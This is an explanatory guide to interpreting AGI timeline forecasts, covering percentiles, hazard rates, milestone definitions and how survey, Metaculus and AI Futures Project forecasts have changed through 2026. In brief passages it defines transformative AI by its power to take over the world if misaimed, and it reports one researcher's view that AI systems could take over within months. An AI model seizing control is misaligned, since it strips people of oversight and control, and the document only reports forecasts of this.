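# How to Interpret and Act on Changes in AGI Timeline Forecasts

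## What an AGI timeline distribution says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything a human mind can do. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and informed people's estimates range from next year to the next century. These forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, models built by small research groups, and public predictions by heads of AI companies. A careful forecast gives a probability to every year in which a defined milestone might arrive, rather than naming a single year. This set of probabilities is called a timeline distribution.

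There are two standard ways to draw a timeline distribution, both with calendar years along the bottom. On the density curve, the area under the curve between any two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives between them. On the cumulative curve, the height at a date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. If $T$ is the unknown arrival date, the cumulative curve is $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, and the density $f(t)$ is its slope, so you can derive either curve from the other. The most likely years are easier to see on the density curve, while the cumulative curve is more useful to someone with a deadline.

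The mode is the most likely year, where the density peaks. The median is the year when the cumulative curve crosses 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year when the cumulative curve crosses 10% to the year when it crosses 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, their cumulative curve flattens out below 100%, and the gap between the curve and 100% is the probability of "never".

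Nearly every published timeline peaks early and has a long, thin tail to the right, because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late. With this right skew, the mode usually falls before the median, sometimes by years. The mean falls later still, and it isn't finite if the forecaster assigns any probability to AGI never arriving, which is one good reason to quote medians.

### The milestones

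"AGI" alone is too vague to forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group, which publishes timeline forecasts, has mostly dropped the word and uses it only to refer loosely to a bundle of more exact concepts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds the term more useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is a useful landmark for hikers planning a route from below, even though they can't say at which step they entered it. Ord adds that this blurry stage has already begun, citing a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued existing AI should count as AGI.

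Six narrower milestones come up often. The first two in this list come from the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the next three from the AI Futures Project, and the last from Ord.

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation.
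- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI for which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without it.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.
- Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and which is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

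Forecast dates for these can be years apart, even when they come from the same person. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI. His colleague Eli Lifland had early 2032 and January 2035. The gap is far bigger in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. The combined answers put the median at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. This is odd, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year difference, though the wording of the questions probably accounts for much of it.

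### One distribution, read closely

Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people who expect AGI soon, co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about AI that takes over AI research. Ord reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he thought AGI was almost three times as likely to arrive later (or never) as to arrive by then. His median, 2030, is a better summary but still hides how uncertain he was. It was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, whereas Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years. The 80% interval shows this breadth but not how the probability is spread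 within it. A forecaster who thought every year from 2027 to 2051 equally likely would have nearly the same 80% interval as Kokotajlo, but a median around 2039.

Ord imagines a smart policymaker who hears the full distribution explained and replies, in effect, that the forecaster has no idea, because AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord concedes that "no idea" undersells the information in the curve, but still prefers it to "four years". Academics may mean a named year as a median, but Ord suspects that most people take it as the date after which they can complain if AGI hasn't arrived.

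Newspapers have confused these numbers. The year in the title of AI 2027 was close to its authors' mode, and their medians were later. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared that old mode with a figure from the AI Futures Project's new model and reported a delay. The medians had also moved later, but part of the reported change came from comparing different statistics, as the group explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The new figure was the date the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of simulated runs with varied inputs.

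The hazard rate helps anyone who has to plan beyond the next few years. It is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before: $h(t) = f(t)/(1 - F(t))$. For a longer period, it is the probability that falls in the period divided by the probability still left at its start. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, so the hazard for each term can be calculated from that split.

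| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability for TED-AI | Chance in that term if it has not come before |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 24% | |

The middle column drops by almost two thirds between the second row and the third, which makes the mid-2030s look unimportant. But the right-hand column drops by only slightly more than a quarter. Someone who reaches January 2033 without TED-AI, and still trusts this distribution, should therefore give it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within four years. That is almost as urgent as the situation in early 2026. The average hazard is roughly 11% a year in the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after.

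The hazard may go down if a forecaster thinks a long wait would be evidence of a missing ingredient. In a July 2026 interview, for example, Ord said that if scaling hasn't delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, improvements to algorithms may not be enough to get there (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

The bottom row of the table combines 2040, 2090 and never, and most published forecasts do something similar. Sometimes the method requires this. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent and fitted a gamma curve to them. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the result could not reflect a researcher's belief in a 10% chance of "never". The formula also determined every value between and beyond the three answers.

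Kokotajlo's figures for the far tail seem inconsistent. In the December 2025 post that introduced the model, he gave a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050, but an 80% interval for TED-AI that ends after 2050 implies at least a 10% chance of no TED-AI by then. Perhaps the 6% refers to an easier milestone, since the post uses "AGI" loosely. Relying on either figure would be unwise, because the AI Futures Project itself warns that the further out its model runs, the more likely reality is to have departed from it dramatically.

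Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is wider. The median is 2038 and the 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. Ord also gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, so describing a 2038 median as "long timelines" can be misleading. These figures imply a hazard that climbs to about 6% a year in the mid-2030s and then averages less than 2% a year over the rest of the century and beyond. Some of the eight-year gap between Ord's median and Kokotajlo's must come from the difference in milestones rather than from different expectations about AI progress, since TED-AI concerns what a system can do, while Ord's definition also requires that science and technology are actually moving twice as fast.

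Kokotajlo's curve is a useful example here but no longer a current forecast. Within weeks of Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Ord restated the 2038 median and the same wide interval in July.

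### What the percentages mean

A forecast of "27% by 2028" is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. A forecaster who gives 27% should think 27 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028, setting aside what a dollar would be worth afterwards. The probabilities for all possible arrival dates, plus the probability of "never", must add up to 100%, and the chance of arrival by 2030 can't be lower than the chance by 2028. A forecaster's calibration can be checked only over many forecasts. About 27% of the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 27% should happen. A single outcome can't settle much. If 2028 ends without TED-AI, that won't mean a forecaster who said 27% made a mistake, but it will be a reason to question the judgment of one who said 95%.

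A smooth timeline curve on a website reflects judgement as well as data. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions.

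### Spread within a forecast and spread between forecasters

"The experts are very uncertain" can mean that each expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure but they disagree. Individual uncertainty is the spread within one forecaster's distribution, while disagreement is the spread between different forecasters' distributions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, shows forecasts for AC from three members of the AI Futures Project side by side, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

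| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are a little over two years apart, while Lifland's own interval spans more than 43 years. A headline about Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreeing over 2027 versus 2030 would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty, which is within Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts. It would also leave out the largest disagreement among the three, who differ by 40 years on how late AC could arrive but nearly agree on how soon.

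Forecasters can reduce their disagreement without becoming less uncertain individually. They can look for the assumption that divides them, as Lifland did in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog about the time between AC and superintelligence. His biggest difference from Kokotajlo was in one input, the speed at which AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's model lengthened that time from 1 year to 1.75 years. Discussing that input could bring their forecasts closer together within a week, but it wouldn't necessarily make either of them more certain.

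A pooled distribution, which combines many people's forecasts into one curve, mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and nobody can separate the two from the pooled curve alone. Ord notes that when Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave distributions in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the three curves overlapped a great deal despite very different medians. If each had given only a single year, their forecasts would have seemed to contradict one another. Survey respondents may also not know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although individual forecasts varied wildly.

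Surveys also introduce sampling error, which is different from both of these. The band that Grace and colleagues drew around their pooled curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because they surveyed about four times as many people and so estimated the average answer more precisely. They warn against reading the narrower band as growing consensus, since the answers themselves had not converged.

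### Width in years and width in proportion

Suppose a forecaster's median is 20 years away, with an 80% interval from 5 to 80 years. Later, the same forecaster's median is 5 years away, with an 80% interval from 1.25 to 20 years. Has the forecast become more precise?

The new forecast is much narrower in years. The old interval ran from 5 to 80 years from today, an absolute width of 75 years, and the new one runs from 1.25 to 20, a width of 18.75. But every figure in the new forecast is the old one divided by four, so the relative width, the far end divided by the near end, is still 16. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has moved left without changing shape. The forecaster believes that the event is nearer but is, in proportion, as unsure as before about how near. A reader who saw only the fall in absolute width might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had learned a lot about the date.

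Published forecasts compare differently depending on whether an interval's width is measured in years or as the ratio of its far end to its near end. Kokotajlo's early 2026 interval for TED-AI ran from about 1 year away to a little over 25, and Ord's for transformative AI ran from 3 to 100. Ord's is about four times as wide in years, but its ratio is only about a third larger, 33 against 25. The contrast is sharper in the August forecasts for AC, where Lifland's interval is nearly twice as wide as Halstead's in years, 43 against 23, but both have ratios above 50. Kokotajlo's August forecast has a ratio of about 9 and was more precise than the other two on either measure.

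Relative width is too sensitive to small changes when the near end is close. Kokotajlo's 10% date was about five months off, and moving it by a single month would change the ratio by roughly a fifth without changing anything that anyone could act on. In the comments under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader observed a growing ratio between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median waits for TED-AI and asked what would bring the two together. Lifland answered that ratios can mislead, because if one median were a day away and the other ten days away, the ratio would be ten but the practical advice would be almost the same. Differences in years mislead too, since one extra year matters more when the event is months off than when it is a decade off. Lifland wanted a measure somewhere between the two but did not have a formula for it.

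## How the main forecasts have changed since 2016

Most long-running forecasts of advanced AI give earlier dates now than in 2016. The dates barely moved in some years, suddenly jumped earlier in others, and shifted to later dates on several occasions. The forecasts may also have become more precise, depending on whether you measure their width in years or proportionally.

Forecasts by large groups come from three main sources. The oldest is a survey by the research project AI Impacts, which since 2016 has polled researchers who have published at top AI venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 follow-up survey, and Grace and colleagues wrote up the 2023 round. AI Impacts published the latest round, from December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

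The second is Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. Two of its questions have been open since 2020. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks about general AI, and the site user Anthony (2020) asks about an easier "weakly general" system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the weakly general system should be able to do tasks that are easy for a typical college graduate. For example, it must solve the mathematics part of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the general AI page from March 2026.

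The third is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry every month. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) also answer the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round.

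| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | 10th or 25th percentile | Median | 75th or 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI | | 2061 | |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | HLMI | | 2060 | |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | HLMI | | 2060 | |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 2027 (10th) | 2047 | |
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | HLMI | | | |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | FAOL | | 2164 | |
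| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 2037 (10th) | 2116 | |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | General AI | Oct 2026 (25th) | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 (75th) |
| Metaculus | Mid-Oct 2025 | General AI | | Oct 2033 | |
| Metaculus | Late Oct 2025 | General AI | Oct 2028 (25th) | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 (75th) |
| Longterm Wiki | Mar 2026 | General AI | | Sep 2032 | |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI | Mar 2028 (25th) | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 (75th) |
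| Metaculus | After 10 Nov 2026 | General AI | | Apr 2030 | |
| The Decoder | Early 2020 | Weakly general AI | | 2050 | |
| Metaculus | Late 2024 | Weakly general AI | Sep 2025 (25th) | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 (75th) |
| Metaculus | Sep 2025 | Weakly general AI | Jan 2026 (25th) | Apr 2027 | May 2030 (75th) |
| Metaculus | Mid-Oct 2025 | Weakly general AI | Mar 2026 (25th) | Aug 2027 | Mar 2031 (75th) |
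| Metaculus | Jun 2026 | Weakly general AI | Nov 2026 (25th) | Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 (75th) |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | Sep 2026 (25th) | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 (75th) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 (25th) | 2050 | 2065 (75th) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | | 2047 | |

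Some cells are empty because many reports give only a median. The Metaculus and LEAP ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so they are narrower than 80% intervals would be. The milestones also differ, so comparisons are safest between rows in the same series.

### Which way the medians moved

The researchers' median forecast for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060, according to a comparison by Grace and colleagues that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. It then dropped 13 years in a single year. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 for the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues give 2061. That three-year discrepancy is a reason to read little into small shifts in this series, but it is too small to explain a 13-year drop.

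Each survey round also reaches different people. In 2019, researchers contacted for the first time gave a median of 2060, about the same as the 2016 group. *Forecasting AI Progress* also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. Anyone who looked only at the new respondents would have missed this 14-year shift and concluded that opinion was stable.

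AI Impacts summarises the researchers' view of advanced AI in the December 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests their forecasts moved earlier again, but without a year we can't tell by how much. The answers were also almost two years old when they came out.

LEAP's best evidence of change comes from a question about AI's impact rather than dates. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the panel forecast how AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the result.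 The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Nine months of AI news raised the average modestly, but individual participants moved in both directions. About 15% raised their answer by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

The Metaculus forecasts have been far more volatile. The median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. January 2026 passed with the question still open. Between late 2024 and June 2026, the median slipped from December 2026 to June 2028, so the expected wait was about two years at both points. The median did not move earlier again until the second half of 2026.

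The median forecast on Metaculus's general AI question was 4 April 2030 in early 2025. By October it had moved later, to 2033, and it has since moved back to 15 April 2030.

The first and last readings both put the median in 2030, but an unchanged date after nearly two years is a move towards earlier arrival. The forecasters of early 2025 gave a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026, and that date passed without it. If they had learned nothing else, they would have had to spread that 25% over the later years in proportion. The new median would then be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, somewhere between the old median of 2030 and the old 75th percentile of 2038. Since the median is still in 2030, something other than the passage of time must have made it several years earlier than it would have been. Part of the difference may come from a change in the crowd, which grew from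 about 1,500 forecasters to 1,900.

Individual forecasters have kept more detailed records. Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020 and revised its forecast in 2022. Cotra's milestone is an AI whose effect on the world would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. Its April 2026 figures for TED-AI below are approximate because the group reported only the rough size of the shift.

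| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | | 2050 | |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | | 2040 | |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Apr 2025 | TED-AI | | 2028 | |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Jan 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | Dec 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | TED-AI | | Mid-2029 | |
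| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Apr 2025 | TED-AI | | 2031 | |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Jan 2026 | TED-AI | | Jan 2035 | |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | TED-AI | | Mid-2033 | |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Dec 2025 | AC | | Late 2029 | |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | AC | | Mid-2028 | |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Aug 2026 | AC | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
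| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Dec 2025 | AC | | Early 2032 | |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Apr 2026 | AC | | Mid-2030 | |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Aug 2026 | AC | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Aug 2026 | SAR | | End of 2028 | |
| All authors, Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | | 2027 | |
| All authors, Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | | 35–65% chance before 2028 | |

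Kokotajlo's forecast changed most between 2018 and 2020. From the probabilities he gave for 2040, the AI Futures Project infers that his median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he put a 50% chance on reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, and his median stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. Lifland came to a similar forecast later, moving from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by the end of 2024. He made the 2022 change after admitting that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

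The group's forecasts have changed direction once since AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author of the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, and suggests reading AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035. Lifland's shift was partly due to corrections to the group's older model and early results from the new one.

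In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, which reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay and rather less than half of Lifland's. The August revision was small, moving Kokotajlo's median for AC about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Some of that shift may reflect a change in definition, since the group had just decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible.

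The November revision was larger. Less than three months after the August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They had just read an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how fast research at Anthropic was speeding up. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas in January Kokotajlo had given it only a 28% chance of arriving before 2029.

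### Narrower in years, about the same in proportion

Cotra's forecast narrowed when she revised it. The probability climbed from 10% to 60% over about 32 years in the 2020 version and about 24 years in the 2022 version.

It's less clear that the forecast became more precise relative to how far away its dates were. The 2022 curve reached 60% in 2050, so it must have reached 10% around 2026. Those dates were 28 and 4 years away, a ratio of 7. The 2020 curve had the same ratio only if it also reached 10% around 2026. If it reached 10% any later, the range between the 10% and 60% dates became proportionally wider by 2022, even though it spanned fewer years.

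The general AI question on Metaculus gives the best test, because there are three full readings of it. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was about 11.5 years wide in early 2025, almost 17 in late October 2025, and about 8.5 in the second half of 2026. Measured only in years, the forecasts would seem to have become much less certain during 2025 and then about twice as certain over the following year.

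The ratio between the waits to the far and near ends of the range barely changed. Measured from the date of each reading, the far end was about 8 times as distant as the near end in early 2025, between 6 and 7 times as distant by late October, and still about that in the second half of 2026. The exact day of the last reading is uncertain, but no day in that half-year would change the ratio much. Between the October reading and the last one, the waits to the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile all shrank by roughly half, so the forecasters expected general AI sooner, but their uncertainty stayed about the same in proportion to the wait.

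For weakly general AI, the range grew from 4.1 years in late 2024 to 5.4 in June 2026, then fell to about 3.1. The ratio isn't useful here because the 25th percentile was only months away for most of that time and may have been weeks away in the latest reading.

The researcher surveys can't show whether forecasters have become more certain about timing, because the 2023 figures include only 10% and 50% dates and the 2022 figures are medians. The AI Futures Project's record can't show this either, because its full January intervals are for TED-AI and its full August intervals are for AC. Kokotajlo's interval is much narrower in August, but AC should come before TED-AI, so one would expect a narrower interval even if he had learned nothing.

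### The late tail

The late end of the Metaculus forecast for general AI has moved more than the median in both recent shifts. Between late October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the 25th percentile moved about seven months earlier, the median more than two and a half years earlier, and the 75th percentile almost nine years earlier. When the forecast moved later during 2025, the 75th percentile also moved the most, by about seven years compared with three for the median. If forecasters had become convinced that AGI could come very soon without ruling out a long wait, the median would have moved earlier while the late end stayed where it was.

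So the late end moved by more years than the median, both earlier and later, but by about the same proportion. The two survey milestones show a similar pattern. From 2022 to 2023, the median for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the expected wait for each shrank by a little over a third.

The 75th percentile is not very far into the tail, though, and neither table contains two 90th percentiles for the same milestone from the same forecaster. The available figures suggest that the far tail is still long. Lifland's median for AGI has moved decades earlier since 2021, but the August forecast for AC, an easier milestone, still had its 90th percentile in 2070. The November forecast gives at least a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2100 in the judgment of most of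 the panel.

### Whether the groups have converged

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have converged. Their AGI medians were about 31 years apart in 2021, 11 in January 2024 and 3 in April 2025. The gap widened to about 4 years in January 2026, but by November both expected SAR in 2027. Nearly all of the convergence came from changes in Lifland's forecasts. Because the two work together and share a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

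LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together, at least on AI's impact. The gap between their averages on the Technological Richter Scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The experts also agree more with one another, as the share whose most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public average rose by only 0.07, to 7.25, so the public is further from the experts than before.

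The panel's forecasts of AI's technical progress are similar for the near future but diverge after that. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

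Experts still disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The largest gap is between the people who expect AGI soonest and the wider expert community, and LEAP's headline median of 2050 understates it because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is 2050. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Together, these answers imply a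 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the date with an even chance is probably in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

In mid-2022, Kokotajlo's median was 7 years away and the surveyed researchers' was 38 years away, a gap of 31 years and a ratio of more than five to one. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about 3 years away and the LEAP experts' even-chance date was about 31 years away. The gap had narrowed only slightly, to about 28 years, and the ratio had grown to about ten to one. These comparisons are rough because they use different milestones and experts, but there is no sign in them that the forecasts are converging.

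The METR estimate has since changed some people's forecasts much more than others'. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up from 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. After the AI Futures Project's November post, the Metaculus median date for general AI was only about seven months earlier than in the previous reading. LEAP's Wave 8 and the researcher surveys can't show any reaction to the estimate because their respondents answered before METR published it.

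## Checking that two forecasts measure the same thing

Two AGI forecasts can be decades apart even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. The forecasters may have answered questions about different milestones, or the same question in different formats. Researchers may have pooled the answers differently or recruited different people. One forecast may depend on a condition that the other lacks, or a journalist may have compared a mode with a median. Some of these differences shift a forecast by more than the 13 years that the researchers' HLMI median dropped between 2022 and 2023, so it makes sense to rule them out before attributing a change to AI progress.

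### The milestone

The 2023 researcher survey shows how much the choice of milestone affects a forecast, because it asked different respondents nearly the same question about different milestones. Grace and colleagues collected 1,714 answers about HLMI (every task) and 774 about FAOL (every occupation). They told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The pooled medians were 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

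*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the medians of the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Half the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities.

| What respondents estimated | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
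| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | |
| Chance within 50 years | | 10% |

The gap appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting and pooling didn't create it. Grace and colleagues point to several differences between the questions that might have caused it. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. In the preprint of the survey, Grace and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have ignored the instruction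 about adoption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods for decision-makers, wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey explicitly excluded deployment. Someone who relied on the review would think the 69-year gap measured how slowly companies adopt new technology.

The choice of milestone can reverse the direction of a change. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median for FAOL moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. Most readers hear only about HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for at least one milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

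Two forecasts can use the same term but define it differently. The 2019 follow-up survey also asked about "HLMI", but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 organisers had reworded the definition and many other questions, so much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 data. The 2019 median of 2060 is therefore weak evidence that opinion didn't change between 2016 and 2022.

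The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's AGI milestone in two different ways in the same post. In the main text, it compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote it describes a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher bar, so someone who read only the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more advanced system.

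One person's forecasts can also measure different things over time. The AI Futures Project compiled Kokotajlo's past AGI medians from what he had said at the time. The 2018 entry comes from a forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity", the November 2020 entry from one of a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry from one of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The history is good evidence of a large shift between 2018 and 2020, but a difference of a year or two between later entries could come from the wording.

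### The format of the question

A survey organiser can get a whole curve from a respondent by fixing the probabilities and asking for years, or by fixing the years and asking for probabilities. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same curve either way.

The researchers' forecasts differed depending on the question format. In the table above, those who gave years put the 50% date for HLMI 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling in their pooled curves, with a median wait of 17 years (about 2040) in one format and 34 years (about 2057) in the other. The format alone therefore moved the date by more than the forecast changed from 2022 to 2023.

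The effect also appears in forecasts for single occupations. Respondents asked for the probability that retail sales work would be fully automated by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

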